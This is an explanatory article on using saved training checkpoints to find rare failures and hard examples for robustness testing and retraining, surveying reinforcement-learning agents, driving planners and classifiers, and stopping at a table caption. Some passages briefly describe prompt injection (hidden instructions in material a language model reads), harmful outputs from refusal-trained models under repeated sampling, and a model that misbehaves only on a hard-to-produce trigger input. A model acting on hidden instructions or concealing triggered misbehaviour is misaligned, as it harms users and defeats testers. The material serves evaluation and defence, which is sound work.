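# Using checkpoints from training runs to find hard inputs for further training

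## Checkpoints, hard inputs and the problem of rare failures

A machine-learning model is a program that relies on a large set of numbers, called parameters, which training gradually adjusts until the outputs are good enough to use. A checkpoint is a copy of those numbers saved during training. One training run produces a series of checkpoints, from a nearly useless early model to the finished one, and anyone who has the files can run any of them as a separate model.

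Since 2018, several groups of researchers have used checkpoints from a training run to look for inputs on which the finished model fails. Earlier checkpoints usually fail more often, so their failures are easier to collect. If the finished model tends to fail on the same kinds of input, the collected failures show where to look. Some of these researchers then trained the model on the inputs they had found. The main question about these methods is whether such training makes a model more robust or only improves it on those particular inputs.

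### Why checkpoints exist

Developers save checkpoints so that they can resume training after a computer fails. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a language-model training run on a cluster of 504 graphics processors, counts 523 saves in 55 days, about one every 2.2 hours during the main phase. In that time 23 runs ended abnormally. Each restart resumed from the last save, so the team lost an average of 0.98 hours of work per crash. Each save took an estimated 18 to 32 seconds, and by Lablup's calculation the team should have saved about three times as often in the main phase.

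The weaker models useful for finding failures are therefore a by-product of training that a developer has already paid for. A few developers publish these checkpoints. The Allen Institute for AI released 267 checkpoints of a one-billion-parameter model, which *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026) used to trace how the model's internal structure settles during training. *Olmo 3* (2025) announces the release of every intermediate checkpoint of the institute's later models. When a developer keeps its checkpoints private, only that developer can use the methods described here.

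Earlier checkpoints are not always weaker. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) measured the failure rates of 50 checkpoints of a simulated humanoid and found that the rate did not fall steadily, so the last checkpoint could not be assumed to be the most reliable.

### What makes an input hard

A hard input is one on which a model fails, or fails much more often than on a typical input. Depending on the task, a failure could be a car hitting a wall, a classifier giving the wrong label, or a chatbot explaining how to defraud someone.

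Because many models behave randomly, a hard input is defined by how often the model fails on it. A language model draws each word from a set of probabilities, so the same question can get a harmless answer 999 times and a harmful one the next time. If f(x) is the probability that the model fails on input x, and p is the average of f(x) over the inputs of ordinary use, then a hard input is one where f(x) is far above p.

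In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show how much the randomness matters. They gave 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer per request, always choosing the most likely next word, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer. When it gave 10,000 randomly drawn answers to each, 74.0% of the requests got at least one. For Olmo-3-7B the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. An automatic judge scored the answers, and even a judge that rarely errs will raise some false alarms over 10,000 answers, so the higher figures may be somewhat inflated, but a single answer is still very weak evidence of whether a request is hard.

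### The price of random testing

The obvious way to find a model's failures is to run it on ordinary inputs until it fails. This works well for a bad model, but the number of inputs needed to find each failure grows quickly as the model improves.

Suppose the model fails once in 100,000 trials, so p = 0.00001. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, this must be at most 0.05, so n ≈ 3/p, or about 300,000 trials. A tester would see three failures on average in that many trials, which is too few to show what the failures have in common and far too few to train on. With a checkpoint that fails once in 100 trials, the tester would see about 3,000 failures in the same number of trials.

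| Failure rate | Trials for a 95% chance of one failure | Failures expected in 300,000 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 300 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 3 |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 0.003 |

After 300,000 trials without a failure, the same rule lets us say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about one in 100,000. Estimating the rate takes even more trials, because a relative standard error of 10% requires roughly 100 failures, or about ten million trials if the rate is one in 100,000.

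The last row of the table roughly matches the case of a self-driving car. Uesato and colleagues imagine a company for which one at-fault crash outweighs 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company would have to test-drive at least that distance to be reasonably confident in the car. In their own experiment with a simulated humanoid, a 95% chance of seeing one failure took more episodes than the whole of its training.

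Rates this low matter because people use these systems so much. At a million requests a day, one failure in 100,000 is ten failures a day. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, warn that a model can look safe in a small trial and still give out dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. *PosteriorBench* (2026) starts from the same difficulty, that sampling enough transcripts to catch a behaviour becomes impractical as the behaviour gets rarer.

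### Persistence of failures

The checkpoint's 3,000 failures are useful only if they are related to the failures of the finished model. The methods here therefore assume the persistence of failures, meaning that inputs an earlier checkpoint fails on are more likely than others to cause a later one to fail. Uesato and colleagues state openly that their approach requires earlier agents to fail "in related ways" to the final agent.

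In the best case, the checkpoint fails on every input that the finished model fails on, and each input either always causes a failure or never does. The finished model then fails on one in 1,000 of the checkpoint's failures, so replaying all 3,000 finds about three failures, as many as 300,000 random trials would find. If the two models' failures are unrelated, the replay does no better than random testing. If half of the finished model's failures are among the checkpoint's, the replay finds one failure in every 2,000 tries but can never find the other half.

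Finding those 3,000 inputs took 300,000 trials of the checkpoint, so even in the best case the tester saves nothing unless someone had already run those trials. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and reward, training already consists of such trials, and the logs can record which ones failed. Otherwise, the tester has to save trials by working out what the checkpoint's failures have in common and looking for more inputs that share it.

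Uesato and colleagues give a toy model of why generalising could work. Write θ for the checkpoint, and suppose the probability of failure splits into two factors:

$$f(x,\theta) = g(x)\,h(\theta)$$

Here g(x) is the difficulty of the input and h(θ) the weakness of the model. The inputs then rank in the same order at every checkpoint, so a researcher can learn g from whichever checkpoint fails most. A checkpoint that fails 1,000 times as often supplies 1,000 times as many examples of failure to learn from. The finished model's h remains hard to estimate, but the search does not require it, because multiplying every score by the same constant does not change which inputs rank highest. They acknowledge that no real model's failure rate separates exactly into these two factors.

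Failures found in early checkpoints may not persist, for several reasons. They may come from incompetence that more training removes, leaving failures of a different kind. Later training may also add failures that no earlier checkpoint had. And an attack can be too specific to one checkpoint. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), one attacker was trained against the latest version of a Go program and another against an older, weaker version, and each did better against the version it was trained on. This is evidence that each checkpoint has weaknesses of its own, though it does not rule out shared ones.

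*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a survey of safety methods, raises a worse possibility. A model might misbehave only when its input contains the solution to a problem that is easy to check but very hard to solve, such as factoring an enormous number. A tester who cannot write such an input will not see the failure in any checkpoint.

Angell and colleagues made a more failure-prone relative of the finished model without using a checkpoint. They added a vector to the model's internal activations that pushes it towards harmful answers. They then sampled from this unsafe copy and weighted each harmful answer by the ratio of its probability under the original to its probability under the copy. The resulting estimates of f(x) matched brute-force ones with a tenth to a twentieth of the samples. They too say the key challenge is getting an unsafe model to produce the same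 harmful behaviour as the original, but they can correct for a partial mismatch because they know both probabilities. Someone who has an input that an old checkpoint failed on has no such ratio and must run the finished model on it.

### Training on the failures

Adversarial training means searching for inputs on which a model fails and training it on them. As a loop it goes like this:

1. Search for inputs that make the current model fail.
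2. Attach to each the correct label or the behaviour the developer wants.
3. Train the model on them, often mixed with ordinary data.
4. Search again, against the retrained model, and repeat.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) expresses the goal of this loop as a single formula. The paper studies image classifiers, which an attacker can often fool by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice.

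$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

In this formula, x is an image, y is its correct label, θ is the model's parameters, δ is a change to the image, and S is the set of changes the attacker may make, for instance any that alter no pixel by more than a fixed amount. L is the loss, which grows as the model's answer gets worse. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the permitted change that gives this model the highest loss. The outer minimum is the training, which chooses parameters that keep this worst loss low, averaged over the data.

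Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent, which moves the image a small step in the direction that raises the loss, moves it back into the permitted set if it has left, and repeats. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) gives the training step that follows, which updates the parameters to lower the loss on the altered images instead of the originals. With this method, Mądry and colleagues reached more than 89% accuracy on handwritten digits under the strongest attacks they tried, but only 46% on CIFAR10, a standard set of small colour photographs.

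If the worst loss really is low, no permitted attack can succeed. This guarantee requires that attackers use only the changes in S and that the search came close to the true maximum loss. A weak search can produce a low measured loss even when the model is fragile. Both conditions are much harder to meet for a language model, since an attacker can type anything. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* expresses doubt that the loop "bottoms out" in a robust system, as opposed to fixing one easily found kind of attack after another.

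Developers can use checkpoints to approximate the inner maximum. They train on inputs that were bad for earlier parameters, or start from those inputs when searching for the ones that are worst for the current parameters. This takes less compute than a full search, but it works only to the extent that failures at earlier checkpoints persist in the current model.

Hard-example mining in computer vision is an older method similar to the loop. In *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining*, Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick (2016) trace it to face detectors of the mid-1990s. Developers alternated between training the detector and adding its latest false alarms to the training set, because there may be 100,000 background patches for every object and nearly all of them are easy. Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick's version picks the regions with the highest loss at every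 training step, so it uses only the current model and keeps no old ones.

### What researchers do with old checkpoints

The methods differ in what they take from a checkpoint.

- Some take a record of where it failed. They train a second model, a failure predictor, on that record, and run the finished model only on the starting conditions that the predictor rates as most dangerous.
- Others take a list of the training examples it got wrong, and give those examples more weight when they train again. This creates no new inputs. It changes how much the existing ones count.
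- An attack can also travel. An altered image, or a string of text, that defeats one checkpoint becomes the starting point of the search against the next. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025), which attacks the intermediate checkpoints of a language model's defence, points out that keeping those files takes storage but no extra computation.
- Where the attacker is itself a model that learns by playing, it may lose every game against a strong opponent and so have nothing to learn from. It can start against a weak checkpoint and move up to a stronger one whenever it begins to win.

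These uses depend to different degrees on failures persisting across checkpoints. A failure predictor works only if the failures of fairly distant checkpoints resemble those of the finished model. For an attack that moves up one checkpoint at a time, only adjacent checkpoints need to be similar, because a new search repairs the attack at each step.

### How to tell whether the model got better

A robust model keeps working on inputs that are unusual or deliberately chosen to make it fail. Researchers measure robustness in several ways, and their results may not agree.

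The simplest measure is the failure rate in ordinary use, p in the arithmetic above. It is what most users care about, but it is hard to measure when failures are rare. If retraining cuts the rate from one in 100,000 to one in a million, showing this by random testing takes about three million trials without a failure.

Worst-group accuracy is a classifier's accuracy on the subgroup of the data where it does worst. Suppose 95% of the pictures are of a common type that the classifier gets right 99% of the time, and the other 5% are of a rare type that it gets right 40% of the time. Average accuracy is 96%, but worst-group accuracy is 40%. Someone has to define the groups in advance, so the measure does not reveal a weakness that is spread across them.

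Another measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an attack makes the model do what the attacker wants. This rate depends on the attack used. A fresh attack is a new search run against the retrained model itself, and a fair comparison gives the search the same budget before and after retraining. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested seven defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a language model reads while doing a task. A fixed set of attacks had low success rates against several of the defences, but the rate reached 50% in some cases when the hidden text was revised in response to the outcome. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), about Google's own models, likewise treats fixed attacks as a useful baseline that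 misses what a resourceful attacker would do next.

Replaying training inputs is a weaker test than either kind of attack. The developer has just trained the model to handle those inputs, so it would be likely to score well whether it had learned something general or merely memorised them. In work by Uesato and colleagues, one baseline tester replayed the situations in which an agent had failed during training. For one agent it found no failures, although random testing showed that some remained.

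## From 2018: Predicting where a trained agent fails from its weaker predecessors

Replaying old failures tests an agent only on situations it has already met. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used the same training records and a failure predictor to find new failures.

They tried this on two simulated tasks. In one, an agent drives a racing car around a randomly shaped track and fails if it hits a wall. The starting condition is the shape of the track, described by 12 numbers. In the other, a humanoid figure has to stay standing and fails if its head drops below 70 centimetres. Its starting condition is a pose. Both kinds of agent trained with reinforcement learning for roughly 270,000 episodes each.

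### From training records to a predictor

The method has four steps:

1. During training, record the starting condition of each episode, how far training had got, and whether the agent failed.
2. Fit the predictor to these records, so that it gives a probability of failure for any starting condition and any stage of training.
3. Draw a large batch of new starting conditions at random, and have the predictor score each one for the agent under test.
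4. Run the agent from the starting condition with the highest score. If it doesn't fail, draw a new batch and repeat.

Uesato and colleagues kept only the last 150,000 driving episodes and the last 200,000 humanoid episodes, leaving out the beginning of training, when the agents failed very often. Training added random noise to some agents' actions to make them explore, so the predictor also took the amount of noise as an input.

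For driving, the predictor was a small neural network. The humanoid failed so rarely that its predictor needed a different design, which compares a new pose with the 32 most similar recorded poses and takes a weighted average of their outcomes. If none of the recorded poses is close, the estimated probability of failure moves towards one half, so an unfamiliar pose gets a much higher score than one known to be safe.

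Each time, the search takes a fresh batch of starting conditions (1,000 tracks, or 10,000 poses) and runs the agent from the one the predictor scores as most dangerous. Using fresh batches gives some variety. If the predictor were perfect, it would be fastest to run the agent repeatedly from the single most dangerous start, but an imperfect predictor may give the highest score to a harmless start, and the search would never leave it. Scoring a batch takes almost no compute compared with running an episode.

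### Why the ranking is enough

The predictor learns mostly from agents that were worse than the one under test, so its probabilities are likely to be too high. This matters less than one might expect, as an invented case of the toy model g(x)h(θ) shows. It has three kinds of track, which differ in difficulty g, and two agents, which differ in weakness h:

| Track | Share of all tracks | Difficulty g | Early agent crashes (h = 0.5) | Finished agent crashes (h = 0.0005) |
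|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 90% | 0.0001 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 20 million |
| Winding | 9% | 0.01 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 200,000 |
| Hairpin | 1% | 1 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2,000 |

In 100,000 episodes on ordinary tracks, the early agent crashes about 550 times, about 500 of them on hairpins, so there are plenty of crashes to learn from. The finished agent would crash 0.55 times on average in the same number of episodes.

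Now suppose the predictor learns the difficulties correctly from the early agent but badly underestimates how much the agent has improved. It gives the finished agent a 10% chance of crashing on a hairpin, when the true chance is 0.05%. All its predictions are 200 times too high, but hairpins still rank highest. A batch of 1,000 tracks contains about ten hairpins, so nearly every test is on one, and the tester needs about 2,000 episodes to see a crash, compared with about 182,000 under random testing.

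But if the last part of training had fixed the crashes on hairpins and not those on winding tracks, the predictor would still select hairpins and the search would find no crashes.

### How quickly the search found failures

Uesato and colleagues ran the search on five agents for each task. In driving, the median number of episodes to a first failure was 5, compared with 1,000 for random testing. For the humanoid, it was 33, compared with 110,000. The results varied little between agents, with the slowest search taking 11 episodes in driving and 56 for the humanoid.

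The saving in time was smaller, because training the predictor also takes time. In the median case, random testing took an average of 77 hours to find a humanoid failure, while the search took 6 minutes after 70 minutes of training, making it 61 times faster overall. For driving, it was 27 times faster overall. Making the batches ten times larger reduced the median for the humanoid from 33 episodes to 11, and making them ten times smaller raised it to 173.

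The last humanoid checkpoint was often not the most reliable, so Uesato and colleagues tested the one that their method picked as safest. Some of the predictor's records may therefore come from later versions of the agent than the one tested, rather than from weaker predecessors.

The replay baseline, which tried the most recent training failures first, did much worse with the same records. On the humanoid, it needed a median of about 10,000 episodes to find a failure, still far fewer than random testing needed. Replay found no failures on one of the five humanoid agents. That agent had learned to cope with the poses it had fallen from but still fell from others, so the tester had to go back to random poses.

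In driving, replay had no usable failures to draw on, because the agents had trained on tracks with sharper turns than the test tracks. Fewer than 20 of the training tracks could also have come up in testing, and the agents had not failed on any of those. The predictor could still use the training records, because what it learned about sharp turns also applied to gentler tracks.

The sharper tracks give a little evidence on whether training on hard inputs makes an agent more robust. Uesato and colleagues report that training on them cut the crash rate on ordinary tracks about 20-fold, so the agents learned something that carried over to tracks they had not seen. However, the researchers designed the sharper tracks by hand, without using a failure predictor.

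### Estimating the failure rate

Finding one failure quickly does not tell a tester how often the agent fails. If all the tests are on hairpins, the share that end in a crash will be much higher than in ordinary driving. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each failure a weight. Write P(x) for the probability that the situation x comes up in ordinary use, and q(x) for the probability that the tester chooses it. After n tests, the estimated failure rate is

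$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{P(x_t)}{q(x_t)}\,c_t$$

where c is 1 if the agent failed in that test and 0 if it did not. A failure in a situation that the tester chose ten times too often counts for a tenth.

The estimate is unbiased, which means that it would be right on average over many repetitions. With f(x) as the agent's true probability of failing in situation x, the expected value of each term is

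$$\sum_x q(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{q(x)}\,f(x) = \sum_x P(x)\,f(x) = p$$

The q(x) cancels out. The predictor is used only to choose q, so a poor predictor cannot bias the result, as long as every situation that can cause a failure has some chance of being chosen.

A poor predictor makes the estimate less precise. The variance depends on the sum of P(x)²f(x)/q(x), which is smallest when q(x) is proportional to P(x) times the square root of f(x). Since f is unknown, Uesato and colleagues use the predictor's output instead. They draw a situation at random, keep it with probability equal to the square root of the predictor's output, and otherwise draw again.

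In the invented example, this rule puts 32% of the tests on gentle tracks, 32% on winding ones and 36% on hairpins. The weights are 2.8, 0.28 and 0.028. In 100,000 episodes the tester can expect about 18 crashes instead of 0.55, and so gets a much better estimate. Again, it doesn't matter if all the scores are 200 times too high, because the factor cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to one.

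But suppose the predictor wrongly gives hairpins a difficulty of one in a million. Only about one test in 1,800 would then be on a hairpin, and a crash there would have a weight of 18. If 360 testers each ran 10,000 episodes, their estimates would average out to the right failure rate, but about 359 of them would see no hairpin crash and report a rate far too low, and the remaining one would report a rate more than 300 times too high.

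Uesato and colleagues acknowledge this danger but give reasons to think it is limited. A predictor trained on weaker agents usually errs by overestimating the risk. A cautious tester can also run random tests alongside the ones the predictor selects, and rely on the random tests if they turn up several failures. This at most doubles the number of tests.

In the experiments, estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence took 750 driving episodes instead of 11,000, and 15,000 humanoid episodes instead of 510,000. The true rates used for comparison came from millions of random episodes. The accuracy of these estimates is better evidence that failures persist than the speed of the search is. A search can succeed by finding the same kind of failure every time, but the estimates would often have been too low if the predictor had missed a large share of the failures.

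They then used the estimates to choose the most reliable of 50 humanoid checkpoints. After 500,000 episodes of random testing in total, 36 of the 50 had not failed, so random testing could not distinguish among those 36. The checkpoint they chose using the predictor failed less than a third as often as the one random testing would be expected to pick. To check the choice, they measured the true failure rates of all 50, which took eight million episodes and 231 days of processor time.

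They call this choice an "extremely naive form of adversarial training", since it picks the best of a fixed set of agents. This is the closest they came to using the predictor to improve an agent. They point out that a developer could feed the failures back into training, but they did not try this, so their results cannot show whether it would make an agent more robust.

### Training on the predicted failures

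In *CoachNet*, Amirloo Abolfathi, Yadmellat and colleagues at Huawei (2021) used a failure predictor to choose the episodes an agent trains on. The predictor, also called CoachNet, takes the first five states of an episode and how long the agent has been training, and estimates the chance that the agent will fail within a set number of steps. They trained it on records of earlier versions of the same agent, citing Uesato and colleagues for the approach.

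After the first five steps of each episode, the training program either lets the agent go on or stops and starts another episode. The probability of going on is

$$p_{\text{accept}} = \min\big(\hat{f}^{\,\alpha} + \mu,\; 1\big)$$

Here f̂ is the predicted probability of failure. The exponent α can correct a predictor whose estimates are generally too high or too low, and μ gives even the easiest episode some chance of being used. With α = 1 and μ = 0.1, an episode with a predicted failure probability of 5% goes ahead 15% of the time, and one with 80% goes ahead 90% of the time. Stopping early wastes only five steps.

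Training only on hard episodes would give the agent an unrepresentative sample of normal conditions. Amirloo Abolfathi and colleagues therefore raise μ gradually to 1, at which point every episode goes ahead and the agent finishes training on the ordinary mix of episodes.

They tested the method on three simulated bodies that had to learn to move forward: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a running figure called the half-cheetah. For each body, they trained an agent in the ordinary way for 200,000 steps. They then trained two copies of that agent for another million steps each, one on random episodes and the other on episodes chosen by CoachNet.

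The predictor could tell failures from successes fairly well. Over 100 test episodes for each body, its predicted probability of failure averaged 0.84 to 0.97 for episodes that ended in failure and 0.14 to 0.25 for the others. The researchers then saved both agents every 50,000 steps and ran each copy on 50 random seeds (numbers that fix the random elements of an episode). They report that CoachNet "almost halved" the number of failures.

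The agents faced randomly drawn starts rather than replays of their training episodes, so the result is evidence of fewer failures in ordinary use, at least in the simulator. But 50 episodes is a small test. If one agent fell 10 times in 50 and the other 5 times, the difference would be only about 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be chance. Similar results for all three bodies and at many points in training make the finding more credible, although successive copies of one agent are not independent tests.

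It is also unclear how far the result applies to rare failures, because an agent whose failures show up in 50 episodes is very different from one that falls once in 110,000. And the paper doesn't report fitting a new predictor to the retrained agent and using it to search for that agent's worst starts. Without such a search, we can't tell whether training made the agent safer everywhere or left a few starts as dangerous as before.

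Updating the predictor during the million steps made only a minor difference to the agent's performance, so the failures of earlier versions seem to have stayed informative about later ones. Amirloo Abolfathi and colleagues expect updates to matter more when the task is harder and the agent's behaviour changes more.

### Self-driving cars

The best-controlled test of the idea comes from Waymo, the self-driving car company. Waymo regularly replays recorded drives in simulation, with a development version of its planner (the software that decides where the car goes) in control. In *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula*, Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) trained a difficulty model on about 5,600 of these simulations in which the planner caused a collision or near miss, and 80,000 in which it did not.

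These planners were not checkpoints from one training run, and the new planner the researchers wanted to train differed substantially from all of them. So the researchers relied on a stronger assumption than Uesato and colleagues did, namely that some traffic situations are hard for planners in general. The results support this assumption, as the new planner collided more often in situations with higher difficulty scores.

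The new planner learned by imitating recorded driving. Bronstein and colleagues had over five million ten-second recordings and compared several ways of choosing a tenth of them to train on. They trained each version ten times and tested it on 20,000 randomly chosen recordings from a later period.

| Training data | Collisions | Any failure |
|---|---|---|
| All recordings | 1.46% | 3.33% |
| Random tenth | 1.50% | 3.28% |
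| Easiest tenth | 4.15% | 5.91% |
| Hardest tenth | 1.23% | 3.10% |
| A tenth, shifting gradually towards hard cases | 1.25% | 2.92% |

"Any failure" includes leaving the road or the planned route. Training on a random tenth of the data worked as well as training on all of it, so the improvement in the last two rows came from the choice of recordings rather than their number. The test used ordinary drives held out from training, so the planner had not simply memorised the training recordings.

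In easy situations, however, the planner trained only on the hardest tenth did no better than the one trained on a random tenth, and sometimes did worse, especially at staying on the road and on its route. Training on the hardest 1% raised the overall failure rate to 3.66%, above that of random selection. The gradual shift worked better because the planner kept seeing easy cases. CoachNet's μ is based on the same reasoning.

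Bronstein and colleagues also tried setting the weights from the new planner's errors during training. One such version reached 1.06% collisions and 2.88% failures, at least as good as the best rows in the table. It still used the difficulty model to sort the recordings into ten groups, but it set each group's weight using only the current planner's errors.

Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Attacks to Curricula*, trained a predictor on pairs of successive checkpoints of driving agents. For each traffic scenario, the predictor receives the situations that the earlier checkpoint met and the actions that the later one would take in them, and predicts whether the later one got through safely.

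It also receives a "behavioural fingerprint", a list of the agent's actions in 149 standard situations. Uesato and colleagues gave their predictor little more than a number for the stage of training. The fingerprint describes what the agent does, so in principle the predictor can pick up a change in which scenarios are hard. In practice it added little, as the agent failed in 88.5% of the tenth of cases with the highest predicted risk, compared with 87.4% when the predictor didn't have the fingerprint.

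During training, the program rescores all scenarios every 25,000 steps and picks each one with a probability proportional to its predicted risk of failure. A second component creates new scenarios by changing another car's path so that it threatens to collide with the agent. Mei and colleagues tuned this generator to leave the agent a way to avoid the crash, since an agent can learn little from an unavoidable one. They checked that the crashes were avoidable with a rule-based driver that knows what the other cars will do.

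They compared four ways of choosing scenarios, all with the same generator, and tested the agents on 98 scenarios kept out of training. The figures are crash rates, with the spread between training runs.

| How training scenarios were chosen | Normal traffic | Adversarial traffic |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 14.8% ± 2.6 | 33.3% ± 1.3 |
| By a fixed measure of difficulty | 14.7% ± 2.3 | 35.5% ± 4.4 |
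| By the agent's past results | 14.9% ± 1.1 | 35.0% ± 1.9 |
| By predicted failure | 11.8% ± 1.8 | 31.4% ± 3.5 |

The agent trained on predicted failures had the lowest crash rate in both kinds of traffic. In adversarial traffic, its crash rate was 1.9 percentage points lower than that of the agent trained on randomly chosen scenarios. This difference is smaller than the spread between its own training runs, so it may be due to chance. In normal traffic the difference was 3.0 points, which is more convincing but still not large compared with the spread. Choosing scenarios by past results did no better than choosing at random. Uesato and colleagues had similarly found that replaying old failures was a poor guide.

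Mei and colleagues report a 26% lower crash rate and 40.6% fewer training steps, but these figures come from comparing their whole system with one that has neither the predictor nor the improved generator. With the same generator, adding the predictor reduced the crash rate in normal traffic by about 20% and training steps by about 19%. Crashes were common throughout, so the experiment provides little evidence about agents that rarely fail.

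Other researchers don't use weaker predecessors. In *Continual Driving Policy Optimization with Closed-Loop Individualized Curricula*, Niu, Xu and colleagues (2023) run the current agent on a random sample of scenarios in every round of training, update their predictor on the outcomes, and use it to choose the next training scenarios from the whole library. They don't have to assume that old failures persist, but each round requires new episodes, and those episodes contain fewer failures as the agent improves. *From Failures to Fixes* (2025) replaces the predictor with a language model. The model reads the logs of failed drives, describes what went wrong (braking too late at junctions, for example), and picks stored scenarios with similar descriptions.

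*CounterPlay* (2026) uses a driving agent's critic to choose where to restart the agent after a failure. The critic, which many driving agents come with, is a model that estimates how well things are likely to go from the current state. The program sets a threshold between the critic's highest estimate in the period before the failure and its estimate at the moment of failure. It then restarts the agent from the latest saved state rated at or above that threshold. If the two estimates were 0.9 and 0.1 and the threshold was halfway between them, the agent would restart from the last saved state rated 0.5 or higher, when it could probably still have avoided the crash.

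The procedure in *SPHINX* (2026) includes the kind of search that the CoachNet experiments lacked. It diagnoses an agent's weaknesses, generates scenarios aimed at them, and retrains the agent on those scenarios and the original data. It then runs the retrained agent to collect new failures, which determine the scenarios for the next round.

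## From 2019: Choosing training examples by what earlier checkpoints got wrong

A simulator can produce as many new tracks and traffic scenes as a tester wants, but classifier developers usually have a fixed set of hand-labelled examples, and adding to it costs money. Several methods therefore look for hard examples within that set, then train again with those examples given more weight or the others left out.

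The finished model is little help in finding hard examples, because a large network trained for long enough correctly labels nearly all of its training examples, even the ones it has only memorised. Earlier checkpoints still get some of those examples wrong.

### Scoring an example by its history

In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) trained image classifiers and recorded whether the model labelled each example correctly every time it came up. A forgetting event occurs when the model gets an example right one time and wrong the next. An example is unforgettable if the model learns it and never gets it wrong again. To rank examples, they counted those the model never learned as forgotten infinitely often.

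Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, used probabilities instead. At the end of each epoch (one pass through the whole training set), they recorded the probability that the model gave to the correct label. Write this as pₑ for epoch e. After E epochs, an example's confidence is the mean of these probabilities and its variability is their standard deviation:

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} p_e \qquad\qquad \hat\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}(p_e-\hat\mu)^2}$$

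In an invented example with two possible labels, the model gives the correct label probabilities of 0.2, 0.7, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.8 over five epochs. The model is right whenever the probability is above one half, so it is wrong in the first and third epochs and right in the others. This makes one forgetting event, between the second and third epochs. The probabilities add up to 3.0, so confidence is 0.6. The squared distances from 0.6 add up to 0.34, so variability is √(0.34/5), or about 0.26. The table compares this example with two others, using Swayamdipta and colleagues' names for the three types.

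| Type | Probability of the correct label, epochs 1 to 5 | Forgetting events | Confidence | Variability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to learn | 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 0.95, 0.95 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Ambiguous | 0.2, 0.7, 0.4, 0.9, 0.8 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| Hard to learn | 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | never learnt | 0.12 | 0.04 |

On CIFAR10, 31.3% of the training photographs were unforgettable in all five of Toneva and colleagues' runs, compared with 91.7% for handwritten digits. A new model trained from scratch without the least-forgotten 30% of CIFAR10 did about as well on the test set as one trained on all of it. When they removed photographs at random instead, accuracy dropped quickly.

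The forgetting counts also give evidence about whether failures persist. Counts from two runs with different random seeds had a correlation of 0.89. The ranking changed little after epoch 75 of 200, and a ranking from one network worked nearly as well for choosing which photographs to drop when training a larger network. Difficulty therefore seems to depend mostly on the photograph rather than the particular model, like g(x) in Uesato and colleagues' toy model. But Toneva and colleagues' experiments show which examples a developer can drop, not how to make a model more robust. They measured ordinary test accuracy, and the retrained models roughly matched the original without beating it.

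Swayamdipta and colleagues did test on unfamiliar data. They trained a language model on WinoGrande, a set of sentences that each have a blank to fill with one of two given words. They then tested it on both WinoGrande and an older set of similar puzzles from other researchers. Each figure is an average over three runs.

| Training data | Accuracy on WinoGrande | Accuracy on the older puzzles |
|---|---|---|
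| All of it | 79.7% | 86.0% |
| A random third | 73.3% | 85.6% |
| The third with the highest confidence | 69.4% | 83.9% |
| The third that was hardest to learn | 77.9% | 87.2% |
| The third with the highest variability | 78.7% | 87.6% |

Training on the most variable third lowered the score on WinoGrande by one point and raised it by 1.6 points on the older puzzles. On a question-answering task, the same kind of selection raised accuracy from 81.7% to 83.9% on a test set that other researchers had built to defeat such models. These gains are small, but the models had never trained on any of the test questions. Because that test set was fixed in advance, it is a weaker test than new questions written to defeat these particular models.

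Ambiguous examples alone were not always enough. When Swayamdipta and colleagues cut the training set to the most variable 17%, the model did no better than guessing. Replacing a tenth of those examples with easy ones fixed this. CoachNet and the driving planner from Bronstein and colleagues also had to keep training on ordinary cases.

### Just Train Twice

Some failures are concentrated in a group of examples, because the model relies on a cue that usually goes with the label but misleads for that group. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, used an early checkpoint to find such examples without knowing which group each one belonged to. Their method works like this:

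1. Train a model in the ordinary way, but stop after a small number of epochs, T.
2. Run it on the training set and collect the examples it gets wrong, called the error set.
3. Train a final model on the whole training set, with each example in the error set repeated λ times per epoch.

The final model therefore minimises

$$\lambda\sum_{(x,y)\in \text{error set}} L(\theta,x,y)\;+\sum_{(x,y)\notin \text{error set}} L(\theta,x,y)$$

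where L is the loss. Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary training. Hard-example mining also concentrates on the examples with high loss, but it chooses them again as training proceeds, while Liu and colleagues fix the set once.

One of their test cases is Waterbirds, a set of pictures that researchers made by pasting birds onto backgrounds of land or water. The model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the table, over-representation is how many times more common a group was in the error set than in the training set. The last column gives an ordinary model's accuracy on new pictures.

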